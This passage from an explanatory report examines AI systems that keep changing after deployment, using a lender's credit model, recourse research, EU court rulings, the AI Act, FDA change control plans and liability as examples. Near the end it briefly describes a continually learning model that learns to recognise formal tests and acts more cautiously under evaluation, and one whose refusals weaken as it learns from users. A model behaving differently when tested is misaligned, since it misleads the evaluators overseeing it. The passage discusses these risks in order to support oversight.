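Even data that arrive at once take time to add up. Suppose an update lowers the approval rate from 60% to 55%. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of decisions it needs from each version is approximately

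*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A lender that decides 100 applications a day would need about 15 days to collect 1,530 decisions from the new version. If it updated its model every five hours, as Cursor does, each version would make only about 21 decisions, and the lender could expect to detect only a very large drop, roughly from 60% to 20%. To collect 1,530 decisions within one cycle, it would need more than 7,300 applications a day. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it passes 1,530 in about a third of a second.

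Detecting a change within one group takes even longer. If a tenth of applicants belong to the group, our lender would need about five months to detect the same fall in the group's approval rate.

Frequent updates cause more false alarms. A system updated every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year. Testing each version for a fall in the approval rate at the 5% level would raise about 88 alarms a year even if the rate never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but detecting a real fall would require more decisions.

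Gradual change is easy to miss when each version is compared only with the one before. If every update lowered the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point, 50 updates would lower it by five points in about ten days. Detecting any one of these drops would require nearly four million decisions per version. The lender should also compare each new version with a fixed earlier one.

A large volume of data does not help if nobody measures the right thing. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, but it took until Sunday to recognise a fault that it had started releasing on Thursday. Repayment data are unavoidably delayed. If a lender counts a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within a year, it must wait up to a year to learn whether this month's scores were accurate. In a year, a system that replaces its model every five hours would do so more than 1,700 times.

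The lender can detect changes in the model itself more quickly by keeping a fixed set of files and running every new version on them before release. Because the files stay the same, any difference in the scores comes from the system. If our applicant's file were in the set, the lender would see its score rise from 30 to 55 in the retrained April version before that version decided any applications. The method can miss changes that affect only files unlike those in the set, and it does not show whether the world has changed.

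Comparing a system's decisions on the same cases before and after an update can reveal changes that the overall approval rate does not show. If an update turns 30 approvals into refusals and 30 refusals into approvals, the rate stays the same, but 60 people get a different decision.

### Advice that expires

People act on explanations after they receive them, sometimes months later. Suppose the lender refuses our applicant in March and accurately explains that paying the debt would have brought the score to 70. The applicant pays it over the summer. In the meantime the lender retrains, this time with a result that counts short residence much more heavily:

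| On the applicant's file | March version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 | 80 |
| Under a year at the current address | 70 | 45 |
| An unpaid debt | 60 | 60 |
| Both problems | 30 | 25 |

If the applicant reapplies before completing a year at the address, the score is 45 and the lender refuses again. The explanation was faithful and still accurately describes the March refusal, but following it no longer leads to approval. An applicant who had instead completed the year without paying the debt would now score 60 and be approved.

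*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) credits Ferrario and Loi with the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for advice that a model update makes invalid. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju were the first to try to study how updates affect such advice. They proved a lower bound on the probability that the advice fails, and a trade-off between that probability and the effort needed to follow the advice.

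The trade-off arises because standard methods look for the smallest change that reverses a decision, which usually puts the person only just past the threshold. Clearing both problems would be safer for our applicant, because it would give a score of 80 under either version, but it is more than the March version required. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for advice that still works after the worst change to the model within set limits, and prove a limit on how much more the person must change. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that works across many models that fit the data almost equally well.

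Whether these methods work depends on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated advice for small neural networks trained on four datasets, then tested the same advice on 1,000 altered models per dataset. The alterations fell into eight types, which changed the networks' ordinary predictions by different amounts:

| Type of change | Share of predictions that changed, on average |
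|---|---|
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |
| Same data, different random start | 4.57% |
| Different network size | 4.69% |
| Retraining on a resampled dataset | 4.92% |

Advice can fail much more often than ordinary predictions change. On a breast-cancer dataset, a standard method's suggestions remained valid for 96% of the models with small weight changes but only 50% of those retrained from a different random start. For another method, which comes with a guarantee against small weight changes, the figures were 94% and 11%. The guarantee was correct, but it did not cover retraining, which is what lenders usually do.

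Nobody can follow advice to alter a tumour, so the cancer data test the mathematics rather than real recourse. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the method with the guarantee did far better, surviving 94.7% of all the changes. RobX, the most reliable method, survived at least 99.4% of the changes for every dataset and type of change. Its advice would move the person well inside the region of favourable decisions, so it generally requires the person to change more. A stricter setting of RobX increased the size of the suggested change on the credit data by about 43% without making the advice noticeably more reliable. These results come from retraining on similar data, so they are little guide to how the advice would fare with a model trained after a recession.

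Advice can also stop working when the model stays fixed. An applicant might plan to wait out the year, but a rent increase could force a move and restart the waiting period. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) show that advice can become invalid when people's circumstances follow a trend, and that methods meant to cope with uncertainty do worse as the trend gets stronger. Their method takes time into account, but it needs a reasonable forecast of how conditions will change.

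A lender can tell applicants how long its advice will hold without making a forecast. It could put an expiry date in the refusal letter and, until that date, also assess returning applicants with the version of the model it used to refuse them. It would sometimes have to lend to people who are too risky according to its new model, but applicants would know before acting on the advice how long they could rely on it.

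### What later updates do to earlier learning

Updates intended to teach a model something new can disturb what it learned before. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3 on invented facts, one after another, and kept testing them on the earlier facts. After 20 further updates, models that had learned a fact from a bare statement answered questions about it correctly 1% of the time, compared with 46% for models whose training had included many varied restatements of the fact.

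The weights still held the forgotten facts. The models still assigned them most of the extra probability that training had added, but because of new updates, the questions that used to retrieve them produced other answers. Among facts learned from bare statements, 70% of the wrong answers contained the fact learned most recently. None of the remedies in the study kept the earlier facts retrievable, although including a forgotten fact in the prompt restored accuracy to between 77% and 80% for facts learned from varied material.

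The rates for invented facts may not apply to lending rules. Still, if a lender trains a language model to ignore disputed debts and then teaches it 20 other rules, the lender should retest the first rule after each update or keep it in the written instructions, where an auditor can also read it. If the current version counts a disputed debt against someone, that is weak evidence that the version in use a year ago did too.

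Forgetting is less of a problem in some settings. The methods in the Bosch study predicted maintenance needs better than the alternatives as new product configurations arrived and earlier ones stayed in operation. But the task was narrow and had a clear measure of success on every configuration, so losses were easy to detect.

Evidence from inside a model may also need to be gathered again when the model changes. Sparse autoencoders are tools that separate a model's internal activity into features, and training one for each new version takes a lot of computing power. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, still worked well after pruning, which removes some of a model's connections to make it smaller. Because pruning doesn't add anything new to what a model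 has learned, this is only weak evidence about what happens after further training. An expert who had identified a feature for ethnicity in the March version would have to repeat the test on the new version.

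## How the law treats a system that changes after approval

When software revises its own rules while in use, the authority that runs it may be unable to say which rules were applied to a particular person. Between 2018 and 2023, France's Constitutional Council, the Court of Justice of the EU and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court each set limits on public authorities' use of such software. Whether a private lender in the EU must have an updated model assessed again depends mainly on the AI Act, whose main duties for such systems start in December 2027.

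### Three rulings on self-revising software

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a statute that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that if an algorithm revised its own rules, an authority could not know which rules had produced a decision, and nobody could publish them beforehand.

The Council upheld the statute but barred decisions based solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It reasoned that the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case.

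An authority can still retrain a model if it checks and approves the new version before using it. The Council did not specify how thorough the check must be. If a program tested and released a new version every five hours with no official involved, the authority would struggle to show that it had validated the rules.

The Council also held that an authority may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. These limits do not prevent an official from consulting a self-revising score and then making the decision personally.

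In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU interpreted the EU directive under which airlines hand over passengers' booking data. National units check the data against databases and against criteria for finding people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires these criteria to be "pre-determined", and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review".

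The units must review the criteria regularly, update them as circumstances change and use experience to reduce false matches. A member of staff must also examine every match individually, and the unit must document the processing. If the person matched goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs worked. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat.

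The judgment is less clear about a model that learned from data but stays fixed until a person approves a new version. Such a model does not modify itself, so it seems to fall outside the ban. But the CJEU also objected that AI can be too opaque for anyone to understand why it flagged someone, which may deprive that person of an effective remedy. That objection also applies to a fixed model if nobody can understand its decisions.

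Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg letting the police analyse large amounts of stored personal data by computer were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The judges were concerned that self-learning systems can refine police profiles or create new ones, and that the results become increasingly difficult for people to scrutinise. The police may therefore use such systems only with special procedural safeguards.

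The rule is stricter for preventive analysis. If a legislature lets the police analyse data before specific facts indicate a danger to life, liberty or a similarly important interest, the statute must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. It must also limit how the software may match data. The Federal Constitutional Court did not accept a cautious configuration chosen by the police as a substitute for limits in the statute.

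| Ruling | Where it applies | What it forbids | Human control that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Public authorities' decisions based solely on an algorithm | Self-revision without the authority's control and validation | The authority approves each revision and can explain its effect on the person |
| CJEU, 2022 | Screening of air passengers' data | Self-learning systems that change criteria or weights without human intervention or review | People set and regularly review the criteria, and examine every match |
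| Germany, 2023 | Automated analysis of police data | Self-learning systems before there is an identifiable danger, and unsafeguarded ones after that | None before an identifiable danger; after that, special safeguards that the judges did not define |

### The AI Act's test for a change

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before releasing it. The provider is generally the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

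A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains the test in a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. The series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the test is. Article 3(23) and the related provisions lead to these steps:

1. Establish that the system is high-risk and already on the market or in service.
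2. Compare the change with the initial conformity assessment. If the provider foresaw or planned the change there, it is not a substantial modification.
3. Otherwise, ask whether the change affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.
4. If it does either, treat the system as new and assess it again.

If another company makes the substantial modification, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider generally has to give the new provider information and technical access.

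Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The provider cannot list the future weights of a model that learns from its users, but it can describe how the model will learn and set limits on its performance. Schnurr writes that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

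The wording leaves some doubt about how much proof is needed to require a new assessment. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance. *Recital 128*, in the preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A regulator could cite the recital to argue that a serious possibility is enough, but only the article is binding.

Suppose the example lender is the provider of its own scoring model. Its initial assessment allows for retraining every April on the same kinds of data, as long as no more than 5% of approved borrowers default. The March version approves 95 of every 100 applicants, and 4% of those borrowers default. The April version also approves the five applicants who have both an unpaid debt and a short residence. If 30% of those five default, the overall rate becomes

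(95 × 4% + 5 × 30%) / 100 = 5.3%

which is over the limit. But the lender could not easily check this before release, because it has no repayment records for people it used to refuse.

For credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does its own conformity assessment. A lender can therefore write a broad plan for future changes without anyone outside the company approving it, although authorities can challenge the plan later. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who must reassess the system when it changes.

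### Four changes that are hard to classify

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance data and adds video analysis, these changes together are probably a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered them. Smaller changes are harder to classify, and Schnurr leaves most of them undecided.

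Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications might slightly shift the system's accuracy between demographic groups. If the provider planned the retraining and set limits for each group, a small shift within those limits should need no new assessment. A plan only to retrain every year is much weaker support for skipping the assessment, because it covers the retraining but not its effect on the groups.

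The retailer might instead use settings the vendor provides to change the scoring weights and lower the cutoff for its shortlist. This changes no code or training data, but it can change the outcomes a great deal. If our lender raised its cutoff from 50 to 65, it would start refusing people whose only problem is an unpaid debt, and refusals would rise from 5 to 20 in every 100 applicants. The vendor's assessment might cover a range of settings, but if it covers only the original cutoff, a customer who changes the cutoff could become the provider without realising it.

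A vendor may also replace the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer one that is significantly more or less accurate. The vendor can hardly predict how a supplier's next model will behave, but it can specify tests that any replacement must pass. It is unclear whether passing those tests makes the replacement a "planned" change. The argument that it does is good if the tests cover every requirement the new model could affect, but poor if they measure only average accuracy.

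The hospital example is the most difficult because every part can comply while the whole becomes less safe. Four systems from different vendors work in sequence:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, with more caution for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C warns staff if a patient deteriorates on the ward, and is quicker to raise an alarm for those patients.
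- System D helps to allocate beds, partly from C's results.

System A's vendor updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, as its change control plan allows. If the update moves a patient from the high-risk class to the low-risk one, System C will require clearer signs of trouble before it alerts a nurse, although nobody has changed C or tested it with the new risk classes. The alarm may come too late even if the new estimate of surgical risk is right.

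Assessing each system separately would miss this. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help that a high-risk system's provider needs, and requires providers to monitor systems after release. Schnurr considers both duties relevant but finds little in the Act about when one company must notify another of a change. Lending has the same weakness, as Equifax's server fault showed.

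If a provider runs an A/B test on loan applicants, authorities could regard this as research or as use of a modified system. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions, with a test plan, oversight by the authorities and informed consent. An applicant refused by the experimental version still doesn't get the loan, so the lender needs to record which version assessed each person.

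The European Commission has promised guidelines that could settle some of these cases. Its May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have come out by early December.

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not require reassessment, as European guidance on medical software already does. In Schnurr's view, routine updates should generally not require reassessment, but the Commission could consider requiring a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. That check would add to providers' costs. Without it, a provider could greatly change a system after assessing it, through a series of updates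 each too small to trigger reassessment.

### Approved plans for changing medical devices

American regulators faced this problem early because software that reads scans or monitors patients can count as a medical device. In a 2019 discussion paper, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input. A company generally needed a new review before making a significant change. This protected patients from untested updates but could delay improvements.

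The FDA proposed reviewing some future changes in advance. In February 2020 it authorised software that guides users through heart ultrasound scans, together with a plan for modifying it. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. A change control plan has three parts, which we can compare with what a lender might write:

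| Part of the plan | What a device maker must provide | What a lender's version might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Yearly retraining with the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with criteria for passing | A fixed set of test files, error limits for each group, and a way to restore the old version |
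| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how it will control the risks | Who might newly face refusal, and how the lender would notice |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without another application, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, but the company must specify the tests beforehand in either case. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process. The statute also stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. When a company seeks clearance by comparing its product with an existing device, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan.

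By the middle of 2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries, but only a small minority of those devices had an authorised plan. An authorised plan is good evidence of what a company agreed to test, and companies describe their plans in public summaries. But they do not have to publish the test results for every update, so outsiders can rarely tell whether devices improved, stayed the same or got worse.

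The approach would be harder to apply to lending, where nothing like a biopsy can later confirm whether a refusal was correct. The FDA also reviews the device maker's plan before the company can rely on it, while a European lender that assesses its own scoring model has no such reviewer.

### Oversight of systems that keep learning

A company with a change control plan has to say in advance how its system may change, which is difficult if the model learns from whatever its users do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far the model can drift, logging updates, separating the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed, and certifying the system continuously. It also proposes monitoring models' internal mechanisms. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

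A limit on drift would set a measurable distance that a system could move from the version evaluators tested before it needed a new evaluation. For a lender, the distance could be the share of a fixed set of applications that the two versions decide differently. If those applications match the applicant pool described earlier, the April version differs on 5% of them because it approves everyone with both problems, so a 3% limit would trigger a new evaluation.

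But the same limit would miss an update that reversed every decision about a group making up 1% of applicants, so a lender would need separate limits for smaller groups. The measure also doesn't distinguish improvements from faults, so correcting the Arkansas coding errors would have counted as drift from the faulty version. It therefore makes more sense to re-examine a system that exceeds the limit than to ban further change.

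Logs of what a model learned would help investigators work out when and how its behaviour changed. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and operators must generally keep those logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for disputes that last for years, as CK's did in Vienna.

Rerunning a decision also requires the model's weights, but storing them need not be expensive. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If it were updated every five hours, keeping all 1,750 versions from a year would take about 25 terabytes, which a bank could easily afford. A credit scorecard would need almost no space. Storage would cost much more if each customer had a separate model that kept learning.

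Separating the fixed parts of a system from the parts that learn would reduce the checking needed after each update. A lender could let a language model learn to read applicants' letters while keeping the scoring table fixed and under version control, so that an auditor could confirm the table had not changed. The lender would still have to test the model, because the same table gives a different score if the model starts marking disputed debts as unpaid.

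Separation is much harder inside a single neural network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. If users often push back against refusals and turn out to have legitimate reasons, a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even without an attacker.

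Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. They would see problems sooner but, like the operator, would have to wait for enough decisions to detect a change. They would also need staff and secure access for every system they certified. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends that evaluators at least state how long their findings remain valid. For a model that keeps learning, a limit based on the number of updates may be more useful than a date.

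If researchers knew which 50 features in a model made it refuse harmful requests, checking those features after every update could be faster than trying thousands of prompts. They might also see a mechanism weaken before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a model that isn't changing, and models often have several routes to the same output, so finding that a useful feature survived an update is weak evidence that the model will behave as before. It would be even harder to show that the update hadn't created a new way for an applicant's ethnicity to affect whether they are refused.

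Frequent testing can change a model that learns from use. The model may learn to recognise formal or systematic questioning and respond more cautiously, so the evaluator would be measuring its behaviour in tests rather than in ordinary use. Evaluators can prevent it from learning directly from the tests by running them on a copy that cannot learn and keeping the answers out of later training. They should also include some questions that resemble ordinary work, because the model could learn to recognise tests in other ways.

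### Liability when users change the model

People whose activity changes a model may not know they are changing it. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent, using the product for everyday work, unintentionally causes it to discriminate against clients.

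The agent caused the change but probably could not have detected it. The developer has more expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be held responsible, though a user who deliberately trains a model to break the law is an easier case. In the insurance example, there is a good argument for holding the software company responsible, because it chose to sell a product that learns from agents, knows the industry's risks, and could restrict the learning or test the results. The argument is weaker if agents keep their own copies of the model on computers the company cannot reach.

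The AI Act treats tools that assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance as high-risk. If a software company is the provider of such a tool and planned for its model to learn from insurance agents, it remains the provider while the changes stay within the limits it set. If the model changes beyond those limits, the Act leaves unclear whether an agent who merely used the product as intended has "made" a substantial modification. Treating the agent as the new provider would make the person least able to reassess the tool responsible for doing so.

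The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. The rules cover harm such as injury and property damage, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on its own, so they would not help a client whose only complaint is a discriminatory price. That client would have to rely on discrimination law, which generally holds the business that treated the client unfairly liable, whatever software it used. The business could then try to recover the compensation it paid from its suppliers.

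Stored versions would help settle that second dispute. Suppose an expert runs the client's file through the developer's original model, the software company's version and the version the agent was using. If the price is €100 in the first two and €130 in the third, the increase came from something the model learned in use. If changing only the client's ethnicity brings the price back to €100, the expert also has strong evidence of what it learned. But neither result shows who should have prevented the increase.

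Collecting this evidence intrudes on privacy. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could raise serious privacy concerns, and that making users and intermediaries liable could discourage them from adopting the technology. In the insurance case, a full log of what the model learned would contain details about other clients. The software company could delete those details after a set period and keep only the dated weights and test results. It could then show when the model began to discriminate, but might not be able to show which interactions caused it.
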